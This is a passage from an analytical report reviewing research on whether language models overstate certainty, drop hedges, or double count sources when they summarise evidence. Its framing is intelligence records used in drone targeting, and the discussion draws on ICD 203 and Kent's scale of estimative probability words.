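The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that this improved Haiku's answers when the reports were fully dependent, but made Opus's and Sol's answers worse when the reports were independent, because both models followed the instruction and ignored good evidence. They also tried telling the models that copies add nothing but that separate reports from one source may add something. This milder note did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models they tested, but it helped Haiku much less with fully dependent reports.

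Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. On two further topics, GPT-5.5's false confirmations fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave independent trials proper weight. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake every time even with the labels.

Software can also remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of about 15,000 real news articles and showed Phi-4 only one report from each group of suspected copies. The share of copied false claims it accepted fell from roughly 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Text matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded, so the researchers added a second test that checks whether a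 report contains any new names.

A scoring guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) goes further by counting evidence roots. Reposts of one press release count as one root, while two reporters who each interview witnesses count as two. An article that only says "multiple outlets report" adds no root.

All of these methods require knowing, or at least guessing well, where a report came from. Bara proves that the reports alone aren't always enough to determine this. Two independent witnesses may use the same words, and two paraphrases of one document may look unrelated. In his experiment, the output of a similarity-based filter changed a lot when the wording changed but hardly at all when he quadrupled the number of separate sources. A reliable count therefore depends on provenance, the record of where each piece of information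 came from.

### Overconfidence inherited and added

A faithful summary repeats any overconfidence in the record, and a less faithful one can add more. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, r the figure in the record, and b what the reader believes after reading the summary. Then

b − p = (r − p) + (b − r).

The summary inherits r − p and adds b − r. The table applies this to the limp, for which p is 0.83.

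| Record's figure | Summary | Reader's belief | Inherited | Added |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.83 | "83% likely to be the courier" | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 | "This is the courier", taken as fact | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.98 | "98% likely to be the courier" | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.98 | "This is the courier", taken as fact | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A test that compares summaries with records would pass the third summary, which repeats the record exactly, and would find little wrong with the fourth, although its reader is as overconfident as the reader of the second. The language model could therefore test well while the people using it remained badly misinformed. Detecting the overconfidence inherited from the record requires a calibration check on the record itself, and no agency has published one for the names of people.

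A summariser that has only the final figure can't correct the inherited part, even if its summary is accurate. One record might reach 0.98 from three independent clues and another from a single clue counted three times. If both records contain only the name and the number, they are identical, and the same accurate summary fits both. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about software built from several components. If one component fails to pass on a sign of uncertainty, human oversight at the end can't restore it.

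A model with access to the original reports might improve on the record by detecting that the bulletin and the analyst's note both go back to one drone crew and warning the reader. But that access would also let it make the mistake GPT-5.5 made with the medical papers, and the summary would then add its own double counting.

Summaries can also make the fusion software count the same evidence twice. If an analyst saves a model's paragraph about track 1 in the database, a later search may return it as another report about the courier. To measure the effect of such repetition, Bara had a language model extract estimates from invented documents, then combined them with a formula that assumed they were independent. The stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates drawn from the same evidence.

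## Whether language models change the certainty of what they rewrite

The third premise is that language models add overconfidence, by making claims sound more certain than they were in the source or by leaving out caveats. Nearly all the evidence comes from science and medicine, where researchers can compare an original with its rewrite.

### Measuring how sure a text sounds

Belem and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. If a model turns x into y, the change is

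δ = c(y) − c(x),

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero. Because this rate mixes rises and falls, the researchers also report each separately.

They could not measure c directly from a text, so they estimated the change by comparing the texts in each pair. They gave both texts, labelled only "Text A" and "Text B", to a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. It picked one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

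To check this judge, 129 people compared the certainty of 240 of the pairs, 20 pairs each. The average person's answers correlated with everyone else's average at 0.34, and the model's at 0.47 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). The model is therefore a better stand-in for the typical reader than a randomly chosen reader. But the readers agreed with each other only weakly (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so a rate over hundreds of sentences is meaningful but a verdict on a single sentence doesn't mean much.

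The measure also counts small shifts. When the researchers counted only the "clearly" verdicts, distortion fell from 44–75% to 4–16% in one of their tasks, rewriting findings as news. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

### One sentence at a time

The five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. The models were prompted to paraphrase the science sentences or make them fit for the *New York Times*, and to paraphrase the X-ray sentences or put them in plain language that a patient could follow. The last two columns of the table show the number of rises in certainty for each fall.

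| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
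| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A typical increase in certainty is easy to miss. One finding was that professional culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in how doctors prescribe antibiotics. Claude paraphrased this as saying that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but two of them raised and lowered it about equally often in science text, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. The Llama result may depend on the judge, because an older classifier that the researchers used as a cross-check rated 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases as more certain than the original and only 1.2% as less certain.

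The least certain sentences changed the most. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of the science sentences, and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Some of this is unavoidable because a sentence that already sounds certain can't become much more certain, but that wouldn't make increases more common than decreases. For the X-ray sentences, the corresponding figures were 25% to 30% and less than 16%. This pattern is a problem for targeting summaries, where caveats matter most for the weakest identifications.

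### Do bigger models do better?

Most of the models in the table are small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tried larger models from three of the companies on two of the tasks. The falls are the totals minus the rises they report.

| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | X-ray paraphrase: surer | X-ray paraphrase: less sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
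| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4 is a counterexample on science news, since it toned findings down twice as often as it played them up. Claude's total distortion on that task fell with model size, from 74.8% for Haiku to 55.7% for Opus. Size helped less with the X-ray sentences. All three of these models made about one in six sound more certain, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini rarely made one sound less certain.

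The researchers ran these experiments between March and May 2026, before the release of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Those two models came very close to the exact probabilities in Shao and colleagues' test of double counting. But a model that combines probabilities well may still word them carelessly, so that result doesn't show how the two would do in these experiments.

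### Whole reports

The evidence against the premise is better for longer texts. When the five original models rewrote the full findings section of 800 X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Llama and Qwen3 raised it about as often as they lowered it. On 500 scientific abstracts, however, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of sentences, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell.

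The 2% to 5% figure understates the risk to doubtful sentences, because it counts every sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report, such as "The right lung is clear," express no doubt. The reports in the sentence-level sample averaged about six sentences. If each full report had only one doubtful sentence, and every rise in certainty fell on it, the models would have made between 9% and 21% of the doubtful sentences sound surer. The share would be lower if reports had more doubtful sentences.

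The X-ray prompts also let the model write as many sentences as the original or list up to eight observations. Only the abstracts had to fit into a single sentence, and only in one of the two tasks. A reply to "where is the courier?" is probably about that short.

The document-level measure is weaker, too. The judge first had to find the matching claim in each text, and no independent readers checked how well it did. For the X-ray reports, the researchers built 160 pairs with known changes in certainty, but they also used those pairs to refine the judge's instructions. They had no such set for the abstracts, and they describe the document-level results as initial evidence.

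A second medical study, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), found far more loss. It collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 findings, along with the words that showed how sure the doctor was of each. These words ranged from "no" through "likely", "possible" and "unclear" to "rule out", which names something still to be checked. Three models then wrote either a summary for the next clinician or a plain version for the patient.

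With an ordinary prompt, the models left out roughly half or more of the findings. Of those they kept, between 34% and 46% still had their original level of certainty, between 38% and 45% had become flat assertions, and only 1% to 2% had become more doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about 50 of every 100 findings in the source, 23 with their original certainty and 19 as flat assertions.

The 40% figure is probably too high. More than a third of the marked findings are negations such as "no pneumonia". A model that dropped the "no" would have reversed the diagnosis, which is a different and much more obvious mistake than dropping a hedge, and the results don't show how many of the flat assertions came from this group. If the scoring software searched for doubt with its fixed list of phrases, it would also have missed any hedge the model reworded, and it would always have counted a missed hedge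 as a rise in certainty. So the rate for a doubtful finding in a full document is probably well above 5% and below 40%.

### Which texts resemble a sensor report?

The X-ray reports are the closest match to a fused record. An instrument produced an image, and an expert wrote what a patch of it "could represent", much as an analyst might write that the truck could be the courier's. A scientific finding is a general claim that a model may have seen in many versions during training, whereas an X-ray finding is about one patient on whom the model has no prior information. Belem and colleagues suggest that this lack of prior information may be why the models distorted X-ray sentences less. If they are right, a summary of a fused record should distort fewer sentences than the news rewrites did, nearer 12% to 38% than 44% to 75%.

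Du and colleagues' clinical summaries are also a good match because of how they are used. A clinician taking over a patient reads the summary quickly and acts on it, as an officer starting a shift does with an intelligence summary.

Some differences could make the problem worse in the military case. Radiologists express doubt in standard phrases that probably appear many times in a model's training data, whereas tracking records are seldom public. The training data may also include information about the target. Zaidan, the journalist at the top of the SKYNET list, had been on television for years, and a model summarising his record could mix that information with what the record supports. A fused record may also give uncertainty as a number, which none of these experiments tested.

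### Five rewrites in a row

A finding may pass through a model more than once, for instance when one office summarises another's summary. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times and comparing every version with the original.

Most of the change in the science sentences came in the first rewrite, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain over later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Across the models, this share grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while the share that sounded less certain hardly changed. One sentence began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). Later versions read "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks like an ordinary paraphrase, so someone who compared the latest rewrite only with the previous one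 might accept every step.

Certainty builds up more slowly over repeated rewrites than simple compounding would predict. If each rewrite had raised one in five of the sentences not yet raised, the total after five would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But half of the sentences started out fairly certain, so their certainty couldn't rise much. The X-ray sentences also had three times as many hedging words as the science sentences (4.8 per 100 words against 1.5), so the models had more hedging to remove. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but haven't tested it.

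### Broader conclusions and missing hedges

A summary can overstate its source without sounding more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary broadened a conclusion by dropping a limit on who or what it covered, changing it from the past tense to the present, or turning it into a recommendation.

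Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a conclusion of this broad kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 46 of DeepSeek's and 89 of Llama 3.3's. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had such a conclusion. Many of the broadened claims kept a "suggests" or a "may".

Few readers would object to some of these changes. One summary, for example, changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to a statement that it "does not" increase them. The same change can do more harm in an intelligence summary. "The phone connected to a mast near the road on Tuesday" might become "the courier uses this road", which presents one weak match as a habit.

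The first study devoted to uncertainty in model summaries, *Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024), gave a less clear result. It used GPT-4 to summarise 150 education articles and self-help blog posts. About two-thirds of the uncertain expressions in the summaries matched one of the same type in the corresponding passage, and the summaries kept about half of those in the passages they drew on. However, the summaries were less than a quarter as long as the articles. Dividing the study's counts by its word totals gives 1.5 uncertain expressions per 100 words in the articles and 2.7 in the summaries, so these expressions were, if anything, more frequent in the summaries. The labels are not very reliable, since GPT-4 also did the labelling, and two linguists judged only about 80% of it correct in a late spot check. The categories also included phrases such as "have to", which have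 little to do with weak evidence.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese YouTube transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges and add a smaller number of formal ones. Losing a speaker's "sort of" may not matter, but in an intercepted phone call that phrase could be the only sign that the speaker was guessing.

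### Human writers on the same task

People also overstate findings, so a fair test of the models needs a human benchmark. The science sentences came with real news coverage of the same findings, and Belem and colleagues ran their judge on that coverage too. The distortion rate was 23.9% for the human sentences and ranged from 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news rewrites.

The researchers point out that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists had different instructions, may have known more than one sentence about the study, and had editors to satisfy. The dataset also included only findings whose news version closely matched the original in content, which probably removed some of the worst human distortions. The gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks.

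Peters and Chin-Yee made a better-matched comparison, because people and models summarised the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries, written by medical experts for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch, were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. But the versions of GPT-4 and DeepSeek tested are now old, nobody had told them to write as experts for experts, and the study measured breadth, not certainty. Other human writers, such as those in a university press office, might also have done worse than Journal Watch.

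The study with the most similar instructions is *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had drafted in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The models changed the meaning and vocabulary much more than the students did, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a Claude Haiku model edited the grammar, the essay said that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America wasn't ready for the cars.

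That study didn't measure certainty, and the students were revising their own work, so they had a reason to leave it alone. Another of its experiments suggests that a model can also make a firm claim vaguer. Among 100 people writing about whether money leads to happiness, those who relied heavily on a model were 69% more likely to end up neutral than those who had no model. The heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, so it may not have caused all of the difference.

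None of these studies used intelligence analysts. They make it plausible that a model overstates more than a careful expert does, but they don't show how it compares with a tired analyst.

### Possible causes

Shortening partly explains the added certainty, since hedges take up words. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But when they looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in 45% to 55% of the news sentences.

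Genre also contributes. When asked to write for a newspaper, Claude and Gemini used phrases such as "scientists have discovered", and their distortion rates rose by 27 and 15 points compared with plain paraphrasing. Science journalism often drops hedges, and a model trained on it could have learned to do the same. That can't explain the X-ray paraphrases, because the prompts for those didn't ask for a news style.

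A model might strengthen claims that its training has led it to support. The researchers tested this by asking the models about each scientific claim separately, and found almost no relation between a model's answer and whether it made the sentence more or less certain.

The models seem able to recognise a hedge. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to place a finding on their five-level scale, it was right 78% of the time. It did best with plain negations and worst with "possible", which it often placed at a neighbouring level. So the model can usually identify doubt when asked, but often fails to keep it when it writes a summary.

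This pattern would make sense if training rewarded confident prose. Companies tune their models on human ratings of answers. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that models preferred confident wording after this stage, and that raters marked down expressions of doubt. Those experiments used question answering, so the link to rewriting is a reasonable guess. Peters and Chin-Yee favour the same explanation. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, overgeneralised less than most other new models, but a single model is weak evidence.

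The two studies have conflicting results on randomness. Chatbots usually pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly towards greater certainty, when the randomness was removed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower without it. They measured different things in different models, so an operator can't assume that a low temperature makes summaries safer.

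### Asking the model to keep the doubt

An obvious fix is to tell the model not to change the certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, one after another, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to make things up, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

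Under the first two instructions, the rewrites still tended to sound more certain than the originals. Only the third roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty. This is a modest improvement, because an overstated identification in one report doesn't cancel an understated one in another. In the paraphrasing task, the share of sentences that sounded more certain fell only from 26.7% to 19.4%.

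Du and colleagues used a longer warning that included an instruction not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The share of surviving findings that kept their certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, and the clinical summaries also left out fewer findings. The best result was 62.5%, with about 24% still turned into definite statements.

Instructions seem to help more when they name what to preserve, and a vaguer request can make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

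### Nothing public on intelligence records

We found no published experiment that measures certainty distortion in fused records or intelligence reports. The closest research is on whether models can write such reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for these two fields, accepts that models can draft documents in the right format, and mentions one system whose citations were 96% accurate. A citation can be accurate even if the sentence it supports leaves out a "possibly" that was in the source. The review found no paper in which a system fully met a stricter standard, with every claim traceable, confidence levels calibrated, disagreements between sources visible and an analyst checking for errors.

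*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on sets of intelligence-analysis documents and judged that they could write good reports from the evidence but struggled with deeper analysis. It also warned that common measures of text similarity give unusually high scores because these reports share so much vocabulary. In the hospital study, one of those measures, BERTScore, stayed between 82% and 86% under every prompt, including those that led the models to turn about 40% of the surviving findings into flat assertions.

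## Turning probabilities into words

The rewriting experiments gave language models text that already expressed uncertainty in words. A fused record expresses it in numbers, such as the 0.62 probability that track 1 is the courier, and a model has to put those numbers into words when it writes a summary.

The uncertainty can get lost in three ways. The software may send the model only the most likely name, without the 0.62. The model may receive the figure but leave it out, or choose a word that suggests a different probability. Or it may state the figure correctly and then reason as if it were 1.

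The last fault is hard to spot because the doubt is still on the page. Suppose, as before, that the courier goes to a certain house on 60% of evenings and the shopkeeper on 20%. The chance that the person on track 1 will go there tonight is

0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.448.

A summary might read, "Track 1 is 62% likely to be the courier, who will probably go to the house tonight." The first half is accurate, but the second uses only the courier's 60%, so "probably" describes a visit that is slightly less likely than not.

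### Kent's "serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts struggled to turn probabilities into words long before language models existed. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a CIA article from 1964, opens with an officer reporting on a reconnaissance flight. The officer can point to the exact position of a new airfield but, as with the white pickup, has to infer its identity from circumstantial evidence, in this case the parked aircraft and support buildings. Kent puts the probability that the airfield is military at about 90%, so the officer says "almost certainly".

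Kent had started to worry about such words in 1951, when a national estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale with five terms. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. They had first tried eleven terms but decided the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that many readers would miss the precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true. A survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative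 Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

Specialists also gave the same word different meanings. Photo interpreters wrote "possible" when the evidence made one use of a site more likely than the others they had considered, but Kent would have called that "probable". A language model that combined a photo report with an estimate could copy "possible" from both and still mislead the reader about one of them.

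### What the official scale does to 0.62, 0.79 and 0.83

US intelligence analysts now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued the present version as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments dealt with matters such as training, and the current text keeps these seven bands:

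| Probability | Term | Permitted alternative |
|---:|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The courier's probability was 0.62 before the drone filmed the limp and 0.83 afterwards. The limp was three times as likely with the courier as with the shopkeeper. A slightly weaker clue, 2.3 times as likely with the courier, would have raised the probability to 0.79.

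| Figure | Odds in favour | ICD 203 | Middle of that band | Kent's scale |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.62 | 1.6 to 1 | likely | 0.675 | between "about even" and "probable" |
| 0.79 | 3.8 to 1 | likely | 0.675 | probable |
| 0.83 | 4.9 to 1 | very likely | 0.875 | probable |

The weaker clue more than doubles the odds but doesn't change the official word. If a reader takes each term to mean the middle of its band, the 17-point difference between 0.62 and 0.79 disappears, while the 4-point difference between 0.79 and 0.83 grows to 20 points. Kent's scale has different band edges, so 0.79 and 0.83 fall under the same term and 0.62 has no term.

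The bands can also hide information that a decision depends on. An officer who should act only above 90% can't tell from "very likely" whether the probability is high enough. The words are also hard to combine. If an identification depends on three claims, and each is "very likely" given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 51% to 86%.

Words can also make a claim sound too weak. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but that calling it "improbable" would sound much more negative than the analyst intended. The white pickup's original 25% becomes "unlikely" under ICD 203. An operator who would have sent the drone lower for a 25% chance might ignore one described as "unlikely."

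Percentages would avoid these problems. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with them in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to the CIA. But a percentage doesn't indicate how good the evidence behind it is. A figure of 62% might come from a swap rate measured over thousands of crossings or from a guess about how fast people walk.

ICD 203 separates likelihood, which is how probable the event is, from confidence, which is how well the sources and reasoning support the judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that track 1 is likely to be the courier" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might remember only the "high confidence". The National Intelligence University argued in a paper released in 2024 that it was time to consider refining or replacing confidence levels.

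A language model that receives only "courier, 0.62" has no basis for a confidence level, because the input omits the sources and assumptions behind the figure. ODNI's text doesn't mention language models, and it leaves open whether a chatbot's answer counts as an "analytic product" that must follow the rules.

### How language models use probability words

Sileo and Moens (2022) found in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* that early language models had trouble with words that express probability unless they received extra training. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with people on some of these words but was still much less reliable at turning statistics into them.

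More recent models come close to human usage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a probability for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

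This bias works against the third premise. If a model uses "possible" for an even chance, the average reader will take the claim to be less likely than that. But the effect depends on the subject of the sentence. If a model writes that civilians are "unlikely" to be in a building, the same bias makes the reader underestimate the danger to them.

The models judged each word on its own, but context can change their answers. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models took the same word to mean a higher probability when they already treated the statement it described as true. A model with prior information about a well-known suspect might take an analyst's "possibly" to mean a higher probability than the analyst meant.

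The researchers also tested how well models translate numbers into words and back. They gave each model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a fitting word or short phrase. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the first by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Smaller models did worse, with an average error of 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points.

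If someone applied the official scale, ICD 203, perfectly and read every term back as the middle of its band, the average error over the whole range would be 4.6 points. GPT-5.5's average error is about the same. Model size seems to matter more than release date, since the full-size GPT-5 models had errors between 4.5 and 7.2 points whatever their version. An office that chose a small model for speed could see much larger errors.

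The large models did well, but the researchers told each model to express the number, whereas a summariser can leave it out. None of these experiments gave a model a record containing a figure and checked whether the summary kept the figure or replaced it with a suitable word. Models often drop verbal hedges when they rewrite a text, so they may drop figures too, though a number might be harder to overlook than a "may".

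### When the evidence never arrives

If the software withholds the figure, a model might still express doubt because the evidence is thin. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) tested a related ability using 400 passages, each with a factual question. GPT-4o-mini was given all, part or none of each passage and answered each question ten times, in one to three words.

Van Buuren then measured how much the ten answers varied. "Confidence" was the share taken by the most common answer, so it was not something the model stated. The other measure was entropy,

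H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of each distinct answer. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more alternatives. For one question about the theme of a Super Bowl, the full passage produced the right answer every time. Without it, the most common answer had a share of 0.4 and three others had 0.2 each, which gives an entropy of 1.33.

As the passages got shorter, accuracy fell and entropy rose. Confidence also fell, but much more slowly. On 148 questions that the model needed the passage to answer, accuracy dropped to 5% while the most common answer still had an average share of 52%. Van Buuren chose those questions partly by their entropy, which favours entropy in the comparison. Over all 400 questions, entropy explained about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and confidence explained about a fifth.

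Neither measure catches a model that is consistently wrong. Without the passage, the model gave the same wrong answer every time for about one question in ten. When asked what AFC stood for, it kept naming Asian football's governing body, although the missing passage was about American football. An analyst who asked ten times would have seen perfect agreement.

An analyst will usually ask once and see one answer, so even a wide spread stays hidden. The three-word limit also left the model no room to indicate that it lacked information, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would have done so in a full sentence. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old by now. A better model may detect that a record lacks information, but it still can't work out that the missing figure was 0.62 rather than 0.95.

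### Reasoning with stated error rates

Some experiments do give the model the figures and test whether it uses them properly. Shao and colleagues set double-counting problems in which the prompt also stated a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved these problems almost perfectly.

Two cheaper models made opposite mistakes. When three reports from one source were independent and agreed, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 3.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna moved only about 28% as far from the starting probability as the evidence justified. If a claim starts at 25% and three independent reports support it, each from a source that is right 65% of the time, the correct probability is 68%. Haiku's weights would give 79%, and Luna's would give 36%.

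The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for Haiku and Luna but allowed Opus and Sol a little, so the difference between the models may come partly from the settings. This matters in a headquarters, where a chatbot's operator may prefer the fastest setting.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested whether models change their beliefs by the right amount as evidence arrives piece by piece. The models watched a coin that might be biased. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip is

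(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far).

After eight heads in ten flips, this is 9/12, or 75%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100%. All seven were open models from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so their errors are weak evidence about the models Maven uses now.

Another of their tests more closely resembles the case of the courier and the house. Each model received a series of film ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer had given them, and predicted that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions didn't reliably improve. A model can evidently infer a person's type reasonably well and still fail to use that inference when predicting what the person will do.

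In a third test, the models judged how urgently patients needed care from messages that might exaggerate or play down the symptoms. They tended to push middle levels of urgency towards the extremes. They also did worse when they took part in the conversation than when they only read it, which is worrying for a tool that analysts chat with.

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model supplies extreme inputs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated, with language models, a psychology study in which people gave their starting beliefs, judged how well the evidence fitted each possibility, and gave a final probability. 89% of a Claude model's final probabilities and about 75% of GPT-4o's were 95% or higher. In nearly all cases, the models had given the evidence no chance of occurring if the claim was false. Bayes' rule then leads to certainty whatever the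 base rate, as in Zadeh's example when a source rules someone out completely.

So the strongest recent models can reason well with measured probabilities supplied in the prompt. They may do worse when they have to estimate for themselves how reliable a phone match or an informant is. In these experiments, the models answered with a number or a choice from a list. The experiments didn't test whether written summaries contain sentences like the one about the courier's visit tonight, in which the stated doubt has no effect on what follows.

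### Using a sentence as a sensor reading

A sentence can also go back into fusion software as new evidence, which the software must then weight. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that the courier is in the white pickup, but a summary states it as fact and the software records 99%. The drone then observes the driver, and the observation is ten times as likely if the courier is not in the pickup as if the courier is. This lowers the probability to 19% if the software started from 70%, but only to 91% if it started from 99%.

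Naveen and colleagues measured this effect with a robot looking for objects that someone had described in words. Three of the systems they compared asked GPT-5.2 for the object's likely position and the uncertainty around it, while their own system used a specially trained network. Each system combined the description with the same camera data.

The main score was information gain, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability at the object's true location to the probability that an even spread over the whole map would put there. A score of zero means the estimate was no better than knowing nothing, and a negative score means it was worse. The table separates the 44 runs in which the camera saw the object from the 10 in which it never did.

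| Source of language estimate | Gain, object seen | Gain, never seen | Average probability at the true location, object seen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | −5.20 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2, in one step | −6.22 | −1.15 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2, furniture first, then position | −1.85 | −2.93 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with an overhead image | −2.26 | −4.89 | 4.6% |
| Trained network | 3.77 | 1.65 | 22.3% |

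When the camera saw the object, all three GPT-5.2 systems scored below the camera alone, so by this measure the robot would have done better to ignore the sentence. They scored above the camera alone when the camera never saw the object. The trained network had the only positive scores in either group.

The first and last columns rank the GPT-5.2 systems and the camera differently because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely. On average, the systems put more probability on the right place than the camera did, but they still scored worse. They were often roughly right, but sometimes they gave the true location almost no chance, and the camera evidence couldn't correct that. Someone looking for a backpack might accept some confident mistakes in exchange for a better average. For a strike, those mistakes matter most, so the logarithmic score is the better guide.

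Discounting every sentence by the same amount only partly solves the problem. The furniture-first system scored 72 on a scale where 3 means errors are as large as its stated uncertainties imply, even when the researchers told it which piece of furniture the speaker meant. A few very large errors probably account for much of that score. Widening all the stated uncertainties by one fixed factor lowered the score to 4.2 in familiar scenes, but only to 9.9 in new ones.

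The robot also had an advantage over a military system, because the person describing the backpack knew where it was without using the robot's camera. A summary written from drone video isn't independent of that video.

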